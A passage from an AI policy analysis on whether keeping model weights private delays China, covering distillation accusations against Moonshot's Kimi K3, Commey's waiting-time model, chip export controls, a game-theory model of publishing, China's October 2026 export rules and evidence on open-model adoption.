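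The White House made a more specific accusation in July, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

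Several AI experts called the US accusations of IP theft against Moonshot "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Others pointed to technical innovations in K3 that Moonshot could not have copied from Claude's answers. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, sarcastically replied that the company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since by his dates Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

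Xian's dates may be wrong. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was publicly available by about 9 June, which would have given Moonshot five weeks. That is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it's long enough to add a late round of training on another model's answers. Even two weeks might be enough for that. The timing therefore makes it very unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. It also has no bearing on Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

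Whether distillation is theft is a legal question that doesn't affect how long withholding weights delays China. If the accusations of distillation are right, Chinese laboratories have caught up partly by using models whose weights were private, and checking customers' identities would hold them back more than keeping weights secret. If the accusations are wrong, the laboratories can get within a few months of the best American models by their own work.

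Publishing the weights would make distillation easier, though. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow, and the developer has no way to cut them off because there is no account to ban. They can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, which is more useful for training another model than the chosen token alone.

### Commey's model of the wait

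Commey treats the delay from withholding a model as the time that those without access wait for a substitute, and assumes that their chance of getting one is the same every week, however long they have already waited. This is called an exponential waiting time. It depends on one number, the rate λ, and the average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months.

When several routes are open, their rates add. Suppose China had a rate of 1.5 per year from its own development and 0.5 from distillation, for a total of 2. If American companies stopped all distillation, the rate would fall to 1.5, and the average wait would rise only from six months to eight.

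The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the developer publishes the weights, that chance drops to zero. Commey therefore measures what a group gains from publication as

gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The longer a group would otherwise have waited, the more it gains.

Commey wrote about attackers and defenders in computer security and did not apply the formula to competing countries. Putting China in the attackers' place and users in the home country in the defenders' place takes it further than the paper does. With q set to 1 for both, these are the gains after one year for two pairs of rates that Commey uses as examples:

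| | China's rate and average wait | Home users' rate and average wait | Gain to China | Gain at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China finds substitutes faster | 2 (6 months) | 0.5 (2 years) | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Home users find substitutes faster | 0.2 (5 years) | 1.5 (8 months) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

With the first pair, publication adds more than four times as much at home as in China, because most Chinese users would have had a substitute by then. With the second, China gains almost four times as much as home users. Which side gains more can also change if the model is more useful to one side than to the other. In Commey's version of the first example, the model is five times as useful to the adversary, which then gains 0.68 while the defenders gain 0.61.

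China's position now looks like the first case. If its average wait is three to seven months, its rate is between 4 and 1.7, and publication adds only 0.02 to 0.18 after a year. But American users mostly don't fit that case. Those that can rent a closed model already have a substitute for many uses, and those that need to hold the weights can download K3.1 Pro as soon as a Chinese firm can. The large gain at home goes to users who need the weights and can't or won't use Chinese ones, such as a company whose customers forbid them. There may be many such users, but they are a small part of the economy.

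Measuring the effect after one year also makes publication look better for the home country. After only three months, with the same rates for China, publication adds between 0.37 and 0.65 in China. An official who thinks the next three months could be decisive will care about the three-month figures, while one who is thinking about growth over ten years will hardly care about even the one-year figures.

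Real waits also vary less than the formula assumes. For an average wait of three months, the formula gives a 28% chance of finding a substitute within the first month. But the major open-weight releases that Raschka lists were all two to six months behind when they came out. If that pattern holds, secrecy is almost fully effective for the first two months and has little effect after six.

#### When publication is better than control

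A government also has to weigh China's gain against the other effects of publication. Commey shows that, under simplifying assumptions, there can be a threshold for the adversary's rate above which publishing the model is better than keeping control of it.

Suppose a rival with permanent use of the model would do 100 units of harm, with future harm discounted at Commey's rate of 35% a year, and publication would otherwise do 25 units of good, net of harm from criminals and other new users. Withholding the weights is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 25 units of the rival's harm. The share of that harm that happens anyway is λ/(λ + 0.35), where λ is the yearly rate at which the rival finds a substitute. This share reaches 75% when λ is 1.05, so publication is better if the rival would find a substitute within about 11 months on average. If publication does only 10 units of good,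 the average wait has to be less than four months.

China's estimated wait of three to seven months is well within the first limit, but most of that range exceeds the second. Two officials could therefore agree exactly on how fast China is and still disagree about publishing the weights, because one expects publication to do more good at home than the other does.

Sometimes the decision to publish or withhold weights does not depend on how quickly China could develop a comparable model. If publication does more harm than good even leaving China aside, for example by helping a great many petty criminals, withholding is better. If China already has an adequate substitute, the government only has to compare the benefits for its own users with the misuse by everyone else.

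Commey also used a computer to compare four policies: keeping control, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing later, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any restrictions. Under the initial assumptions, giving defenders the model first did slightly better than the others. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with hardly any restrictions in 6.8%.

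These percentages depend on the range of values that Commey allowed for each input, so they aren't the odds that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, control is best in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. The amount of ordinary misuse affects the result far more than the adversary's speed does. Control is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2% in the highest. For the adversary's speed, it is best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest.

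Commey says that none of the model's inputs comes from measurement. The paper lists what researchers still need to find out, starting with how long a sophisticated adversary takes to get an adequate substitute. The model helps show which facts would settle an argument, but researchers still have to find those facts.

### Do chip controls delay China more?

The United States can also use chip controls to try to slow China's development of its own models, but its policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government went from refusing exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China by default to deciding case by case. Guidance in May still required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

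Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in foreign data centres. A laboratory in Beijing, for example, could train a model on Nvidia chips this way. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

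Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost the access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If new models came every twelve months instead of every six, the first would be six months late and the second a year late, and the delay would keep growing. A lasting shortage of chips could therefore put China further behind with each model, whereas withholding weights keeps it behind by roughly the same number of months each time.

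This is the best available reason to think that chip controls delay China more than secrecy does, but it rests on what anonymous sources expect from a rule only a few weeks old. Moonshot may keep some of its access. It could also use Chinese chips, find more efficient methods or rely more on distillation, which spares a laboratory some of the expensive work of finding out what to teach its model.

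The record since 2022 doesn't show whether withholding weights delays China. Chinese laboratories went from years behind to a few months behind while chip controls were in force, so the controls didn't stop them from narrowing the gap. But the leading American companies also kept their best weights private throughout that time, and nobody knows how close China would be now if the United States had dropped either policy.

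Chinese laboratories may have evaded some of the controls. The White House also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad and using them for K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia is not neutral, because it wants to sell more chips. If the accusation is true, the controls were easy to evade, but one of China's best laboratories also thought the chips were worth the trouble.

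Effective chip controls would also make American weights more valuable to China. Suppose they cut China's rate of finding a substitute from 2 to 1 per year. Under Commey's formula, publishing an American model would then add 0.37 to China after a year instead of 0.14, because China would be less likely to have its own by then. The controls would also leave China with fewer chips to run the American model, making it less useful there. For the two effects to cancel out, the chip shortage would have to reduce the model's usefulness to China by about 63%. A reduction that large is plausible for a company that wants to serve millions of customers, but much less so for a military unit that needs only a few servers to look for weaknesses in American networks.

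## Who gains more from a release, the leader or the follower

Chip controls affect how much China could gain from American weights, but the country that publishes a model also gains, because outsiders fix the model's bugs, make it faster and build products on it. A government that wants to stay ahead has to consider its relative gain, which is what it gains from an action minus what its rival gains.

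If publishing a model is worth 5 units to the United States and 3 to China, the United States' relative gain is 2. If it is worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China, the relative gain is −3, although Americans are as well off as in the first case. An official who only wants a richer country would publish in both cases, while one who wants the largest possible lead would publish only in the first.

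### A race between two players

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a laboratory or country in a race would choose to publish its models. Each player's position measures its scientific progress. Publishing moves a player forward by δ, the value of what it gets from outsiders, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts good researchers. It also moves the player's rival forward by Δ, the value of what the rival learns from the published model.

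The paper assumes that the winner takes all, so a player cares only about how far it is ahead of its best rival:

payoff = own progress − best rival's progress

With two players, the rule for publishing follows directly. Say the publisher would be at position P and its rival at position R if the publisher kept its model private. Its payoff would be P − R. If it publishes, the payoff becomes

(P + δ) − (R + Δ) = (P − R) + (δ − Δ)

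Publishing changes the payoff by δ − Δ, which is the relative gain, so a player should publish if δ exceeds Δ. (The order of the subscripts on Δ varies within the paper. Here Δ always means what the rival gains from the publisher's release.)

P and R don't affect the rule. A player's place in the race is not in itself a reason to withhold or publish a model, and it matters only because it affects δ and Δ. The leader usually has little to learn from a weaker model, so a follower's release has a small Δ, while the follower may learn a lot from the leader's release.

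Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader starts at 10 and the follower at 7. A release by either would have a δ of 1, but the Δ would be 2 for the leader's release and only 0.3 for the follower's.

| Who publishes | Leader's position | Follower's position | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the follower | 10.3 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Only the leader | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Both | 11.3 | 10 | 1.3 |

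The leader's lead is one unit larger if it withholds, and the follower cuts that lead by 0.7 if it publishes, regardless of what the other does. So the leader withholds and the follower publishes. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither would do better by changing its choice alone. It closely resembles the situation in December 2026, when the best models are American and closed and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

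Both players would have made more progress if both had published. Mladenovic and colleagues give a condition under which the players' choices produce the most total progress. The example meets that condition, yet the two positions add up to 18.3 when they could add up to 21.3, so their claim appears to be mistaken.

With more than two players, the leader's lead is its distance from the strongest rival. Suppose the leader is at 10 and its rivals are at 9 and 5. If a release lifts only the weaker rival, by 3 units, the leader is still one unit ahead. If it lifts that rival by 6, to 11, the leader falls one unit behind. By this measure, an American release that mostly helps universities and small countries does not reduce the American lead, even if it helps them a great deal.

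### How much the rival's progress should count

Mladenovic and colleagues treat a unit of progress by the rival as exactly as bad as a unit of one's own is good. Few governments feel that way about everything. Their paper has no way to express this, but one can add a weight, w, to the rival's progress:

payoff = own progress − w × rival's progress

Publishing now changes the payoff by δ − wΔ, so a player should publish if δ exceeds wΔ.

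A government that wants to monopolise innovation has a w of 1, which gives the paper's original rule. A government that cares only about its own growth has a w of 0 and should publish whenever δ is above zero. The leader in the example switches from publishing to keeping the model private at a w of 0.5, because 0.5 × 2 equals its own gain of 1. Two American officials could therefore agree on both gains and still disagree about publishing. An official with a w of 0.3 would subtract 0.6 from the American gain of 1 and publish the model, while one with a w of 0.8 would subtract 1.6 and keep it private. The follower would stop publishing only if its w rose above 3.3.

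The right weight also depends on what the rival does with the model. A Chinese hospital that diagnoses cancer earlier does Americans no harm, so w should be close to zero for that use. For attacks on American military networks, it could be well above 1. Suppose 1.5 of China's 2 units are civilian, with a weight of 0.1, and 0.5 are military, with a weight of 1.5. The total to subtract is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.9, and the leader should publish, though only by a small margin. If 0.7 of the 2 units are military instead, the total is 1.18 and the leader should withhold. A small disagreement about military uses can reverse the decision even if most of China's gain is civilian.

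### What the game leaves out

The payoff doesn't include money. If a closed developer would lose more in sales by publishing its best model than it would gain from outsiders' contributions, δ is negative and the developer should withhold the model even if it doesn't care about China.

The country's δ can still be positive, because it includes the gains of every other American firm that uses the weights. Similarly, whatever DeepSeek and Z.ai learn from Moonshot's Kimi K3 helps China's position, even though it hurts Moonshot's because they are its rivals.

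Lost sales can also make Δ negative. If a free Chinese model takes enough customers from Anthropic or OpenAI, the American company may end up further back than if the model had never been published. The follower then has a reason to publish even if it gets nothing from outsiders, and that reason is stronger the more it cares about its rival's progress.

Δ also depends on which other models the rival can get. A Chinese laboratory can already use K3.1 Pro, so it has little to learn from Amazon's weaker Ergo. The follower's numbers therefore fit Amazon better than the leader's do, even though Amazon is American.

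The paper also lets a player publish part of a model, such as the weights without the training data, and assumes that half a release brings half of δ and half of Δ. With two players, a partial release then never beats both publishing everything and publishing nothing. But the gains from a real release may not be proportional to how much is published. Suppose the weights alone would bring the leader 0.8 and the follower 0.6, because most of what the follower wants to learn is in the data and code. The leader should then publish the weights even if w is 1.

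Nobody has measured δ or Δ for a real model, but in the paper, the players know both exactly. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest studying players who are unsure of these values, which would be closer to any government's real position.

### Who has used whose models

Chinese developers benefited considerably from Meta's Llama when they were years behind. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's published design for its Yi models in 2023, though it trained the weights itself. In 2024, researchers from several institutions, including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use. The model was small and already dated, so the episode is better evidence that Meta had no control over how Llama was used than that the Chinese military gained much.

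The United States got back some of the benefit of releasing Llama. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers, so Americans could download an American model that a Chinese company had improved.

American developers have since learned from Chinese methods too. In 2024 DeepSeek published a training technique called GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Ai2 has used it for Olmo, and Nvidia used both GRPO and R1's answers to train some of its Nemotron models. The closed American laboratories don't reveal which Chinese methods they use, so the public record probably understates how much Americans have learned. In July Moonshot gave American developers more to learn from by releasing a technical report and key parts of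 its training software along with K3's weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Other American companies put Chinese weights into their products. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to a congressional investigation reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the investigation's third example as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its Composer 2 model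 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

In these cases, the sizes of δ and Δ depend on whether they measure economic benefit or progress in AI research. Airbnb's assistant may save the company a lot of money, but it hardly advances American AI research. Moonshot and Alibaba could therefore be right that their releases do little to help American laboratories build better models, even while American firms benefit greatly from using them.

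Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for the same exchange in larger datasets. Developers in both countries adopted Chinese and American models at similar rates just after release, but use kept growing for longer among Chinese developers than among Americans. Researchers in the two countries engaged with Chinese models about equally often, and company researchers showed only a modest preference for models from their own country.

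American patents were the exception, often mentioning Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments make companies reluctant to disclose Chinese models, so the patents probably understate how much companies use those models. Airbnb's case makes this plausible. Mentions in papers and copies of code show that people use a model but don't measure how much they gain from it, so the study can't establish which country gains more.

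### Chips, engineers and factories

Airbnb could use Qwen because it already had the servers, the engineers and a large business to use it in. Weights are worth most to whoever has the most of these complements, wherever the weights come from. Suppose a country's gain from a model is proportional to the computing power it has available to run it, and the United States has three times as much as China. Any published model would then be worth three times as much to the United States as to China. For an American release, this advantage in computing power raises δ and lowers Δ, which strengthens the case for publishing. It has the opposite effect for a Chinese release.

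The United States has an advantage in chips. Three days after it announced K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had invested in. Many of those companies are American cloud providers.

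How much the advantage matters for everyday use is less certain. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies and argue that older chips run ordinary jobs well enough. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that China now processes more than 500 trillion tokens a day, but the figure doesn't separate large models from small ones. These claims could be true despite Moonshot's shortage, since a data centre full of older chips may run small models well but run one of K3's size poorly.

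China is also strong in other complements. The display maker BOE built its own model from Chinese open-weight models and its production data, and uses AI across its factories to find defects and plan repairs. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a US congressional commission's argument that such factories produce data for improving the next models, an advantage that chip controls do not reduce. For AI that inspects display panels, China may well have better complements than the United States.

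The United States probably gains more than China from released weights in uses that need a lot of advanced chips, such as running the largest models for millions of people. This conclusion is fairly firm as long as chip controls hold. Any claim about which country gains more overall is much closer to a guess, because nobody has compared how much similar firms in the two countries benefit from the same weights.

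Companies within a country also differ in how much they gain from open models, depending on whether they sell complements, the products people use alongside those models. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run free models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned for open models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that publishing Qwen benefits the company because it will increase demand for AI and for the computing power to run it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September quarter of 2025, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute largely to developers who used free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers. A company that sells only access to its own models has no other business that would benefit from releasing them.

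### Why Chinese companies publish

The most common explanation for openness is the shortage of chips. Shao and Graylin (2026) write in *Has the AI race shifted*, a commentary for Fortune, that openness was "not the result of some grand strategy" but a response by private companies to limited hardware. By publishing weights, these companies could leave much of the cost of serving users to foreign cloud companies.

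Jin and colleagues have some evidence for a link with export controls. Around major American policy events, the number of copies developers made of a typical language-model project rose by 0.143 a week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because new models and government support may also have contributed.

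Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip explanation. If it were right, they argue, only companies short of chips would publish, yet Alibaba has China's largest cloud and publishes more than anyone. Meta also published Llama with no shortage of chips. These examples show that a company can have other reasons to publish, but they don't show that the shortage is irrelevant to Moonshot. Alibaba also doesn't publish everything. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that earlier this year it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API, which fits the chip explanation because Alibaba has plenty of servers to run the model itself.

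Chinese founders more often talk about reputation. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and that contributing to it earned the company respect. Respect helps companies recruit. Kevin Xu explains in Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that academics can take an industry salary at an open laboratory and still discuss their research in public. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how publishing could help them find investors as well as staff.

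Chinese companies also have less to lose by giving models away, because they can hardly charge for them at home. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator, and competition had pushed prices towards zero. Foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in Beijing may run the same model on their own machines. Some of them later pay for related services, and K3's licence entitles Moonshot to a share of what the larger hosts earn.

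In March 2024, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He thought laggards might do it because their models had no value otherwise. Moonshot's own models were closed at the time, but the company began publishing its main ones the next year.

By August 2025, Yang was saying that publication was partly a matter of belief and partly a strategy. He said it didn't help Moonshot improve its base model but did help the company find customers, such as a start-up that wanted to train a legal assistant on Kimi K2. This counts against Mladenovic and colleagues' central assumption that outsiders help the publisher make scientific progress.

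Jin and colleagues found more evidence of such help. On standard tests, outsiders' best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The advantage shrank as models grew, which may be why Yang saw little of it. For a model as large as K3, outsiders seem to contribute mostly speed. They also publish many of their improvements, so Moonshot's rivals can use them too, and δ and Δ rise together.

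### Company choice or state strategy

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, calls releasing weights "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". It also finds that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they used to give away.

Chinese policy provides some evidence for the committees' view. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open and collaborative innovation to the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015, and a 2025 policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Provincial governments pay 20% to 50% of some companies' cloud costs for training. Xi Jinping, China's leader, encouraged open source again in July 2026 at a conference in Shanghai.

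But the companies didn't behave as if they were following an order. Moonshot kept its models closed at first, Alibaba changed its mind twice about releasing its best models, and Xu noted in 2025 that ByteDance was resisting the trend toward openness. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They say officials decided to support publication after seeing how well the world received it. Webster notes that Xi's phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, before anyone in government could have been thinking of large language models.

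Chinese companies most likely started publishing model weights for their own reasons, and the state approved because it liked the results. The state could have stopped them at any time, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. For an American government, whether the state planned the releases or only approved of them matters mainly for predicting what comes next. A state that planned them to create dependence might continue them at a loss for years, while companies that publish because they are behind may stop once they catch up.

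### If China catches up

The game predicts that a follower will share less as the gap closes. In the example, the follower's Δ was 0.3 because the leader had little to learn from a weaker model. If the follower caught up and its Δ rose to 2, it would face the same choice as the leader and would withhold its model whenever w was above 0.5. Its δ might also fall, because a company with the world's best model doesn't need to give it away to get attention.

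American companies have mostly published their models when behind and kept their best ones when ahead. Meta published Llama when it was behind OpenAI, while OpenAI and Google publish only weaker models. Chinese companies seemed to be starting to hold back too when Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model, a decision Webster thinks was commercial. But with Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its top models and followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. If enough hosts pay, a Chinese company could take the lead and still find it worthwhile to publish.

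China's government might stop the releases. Webster doubts it would do so for fear of dissidents using the models, because China's internet is closely monitored and the best models need expensive hardware. Concerns about cyberattacks or biological weapons seem more likely reasons, though the government could respond by requiring better safeguards instead of banning publication.

Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably run into any new danger first because they are ahead, giving Beijing time to react. Beijing would lose that warning if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. Kotasthane and colleagues predict that Beijing will start restricting releases around late 2028, once a few companies dominate the Chinese market and foreign users depend on Chinese models. The date rests on their judgement of how those trends will develop, but the government has already begun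 building the means to impose restrictions.

### The export rules of October 2026

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the officials' interest in protecting China's own. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, told the Trivium China Podcast that a permanent ban would waste the most international momentum Chinese technology had ever had. She guessed that officials would look for a compromise, such as letting a company sell access to a new model immediately but requiring a security review before it published the weights.

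On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment, but the announcement immediately required companies to register before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad.

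The ministry's answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), are much more favourable to open weights than the list suggests. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, so in practice they could export as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Selling access through an API, a website or an app would not count as exporting the model. A company might therefore face a fuller review for installing a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers than for open-sourcing it.

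The limits are stricter where officials see a danger. The ministries would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find security flaws. They would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the legal term for data most important to national security, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Much will depend on how officials treat general models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes into working attacks, so it may be close to what the ministries want to keep in China, but it is also the kind of model they say they want to share. If officials interpret the ban broadly, it would apply to the strongest models first.

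Chinese authorities have so far allowed releases. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek, so the approval mattered for transfers of the technology itself. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the registration rule took effect. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the release later that month.

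Beijing now has a point in the process where it can stop or delay a model without announcing a change of policy. If it does what Schaefer expects, companies will take longer to publish a new model's weights after they start selling it. For K3, that gap was about ten days.

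## Whether open weights speed adoption at home

A government might tolerate American weights helping China if they also helped enough American firms. Ding's history suggests that a country gains most when its firms use a new technology widely, and advocates of publication think free weights speed this up. They argue that published weights make AI cheaper and let firms adapt a model, keep data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, so more firms adopt AI and productivity rises. Researchers have good evidence that open models are cheaper, much less evidence that this leads more firms to adopt AI, and very little so far that productivity has risen.

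### What open models save

Competition between hosting companies keeps open-weight models cheap. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 companies selling access to models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of which hosted open models. An open model cost about 90% less than a closed one with similar test scores.

Most customers on the marketplace OpenRouter paid for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens and took more than 95% of the revenue, at an average of six times the price of open models. In the summer of 2025, many customers chose a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. If all of them had switched, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. The same reduction across the whole market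 would save $24.8 billion a year.

This estimate is very rough. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market, and other ways of scaling up its figures give from $20 billion to $48 billion. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Some of those customers may also have had good reasons to spend more. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some customers were probably getting a model that beat the open ones by more than the public scores indicated. Others had built their software around how one model behaves, or wanted a large supplier they could hold responsible if something went wrong.

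The country also gains less than customers save, because most of what an American firm saves by leaving Claude is revenue that Anthropic loses. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a job that costs $2 to run, and hosts of an open model charge $2. A firm that was already paying $10 saves $8, and the developer loses $8 in profit. A firm that values the job at $5 wouldn't have paid $10, but it will pay $2 and come out $3 ahead without anyone else losing money. Only purchases of this second kind increase diffusion.

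Nagle and Yue also calculated how much more people would pay if open models disappeared and their users switched to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. The total was only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion a year for the whole market, because closed developers sell small, cheap models too. The calculation leaves out the value of being able to modify a model, and closed developers might raise prices if they had no free competitors. Even so, a firm that only wants cheap AI can usually get it without downloadable weights.

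### How customers respond to price

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used more detailed OpenRouter data covering over 100 trillion tokens. Most of the researchers work at OpenRouter, and the others at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model a customer chose, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text. A classifier labelled the subject of a small sample of requests.

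One study compared models with different prices and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This probably understates the effect of price, because cheap models are often worse. Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing hosts of the same model from day to day. When a host cut its price by 1%, its sales of that model rose by slightly more than 1%. But some of the extra sales would have been taken from other hosts, so this probably overstates how much a general fall in prices would increase use.

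Aubakirova and colleagues' estimate implies that a 90% price cut would increase use by about 15%, while Demirer and colleagues' implies that use would rise more than tenfold. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, so a government has very little idea how much adoption a free model would bring. Both estimates also measure use in tokens, which can rise because existing customers use AI more, even if no new firms adopt it.

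Open models' share of use has grown. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models' share rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. More recently, the investor Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69.1%. But if closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would account for 73% of the spending even with 31% of the tokens.

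OpenRouter is a poor guide to American business in other ways. More than half of its use came from outside the United States, and its customers are people who want to switch easily between models. Its data exclude ChatGPT and similar apps, as well as models that people run on their own machines, so open models are undercounted. Over half of the open-model use it recorded was for role-play and storytelling, which does little for national productivity.

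Closed models have spread further than any open model. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Hardly any of these users needed to download weights, and most people would not know how to use them.

### Privacy, adaptation and choice of supplier

Firms may want a model's weights to keep their data private or adapt the model, as well as to save money. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) provides some evidence that investors think these things matter. Zhao treated DeepSeek's release in January 2025 as a natural experiment, since American firms that use AI had done nothing to cause it. After adjusting for market movements, shares in American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% more than shares in those with low exposure. The difference was larger for firms that were short of finance and for firms with confidential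 information to protect, as one would expect if cheap, private models were valuable.

This comes closer to showing cause and effect than the OpenRouter studies do. But share prices reflect what investors expect, so Zhao's result doesn't show that any firm used more AI afterwards. Investors may also have expected DeepSeek to force closed developers to cut their prices, which could benefit firms that never use an open model.

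Firms make little use of their freedom to change suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. A firm can still benefit from being able to leave, because its supplier knows it could.

#### Which models scientists choose

Scientists have more reason than most firms to want a model they can keep, because a closed developer may withdraw a model before anyone has repeated an experiment that used it. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used software to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one for help with writing. That left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a model in their research.

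Many papers use several families of models to compare them, so Dunivin treats papers that use only one family as better evidence of what researchers prefer. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used open-weight models. Of those papers, 61% used Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen.

Chinese scientists account for much of this. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the papers with no visible link, about twice as many, used an open-weight model from elsewhere.

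The 9.2% is probably too low, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The papers with no Chinese link also come from many countries besides the United States, and they reflect choices scientists made months before publication.

Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of papers that used a single model family in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, although anyone could still download it. Dunivin concludes that releasing weights wins users only when the model is also competitive, and that scientists were not turning to open models just because they were open. If a government persuaded its companies to publish mediocre models, probably few people would use them.

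### Obstacles that weights don't remove

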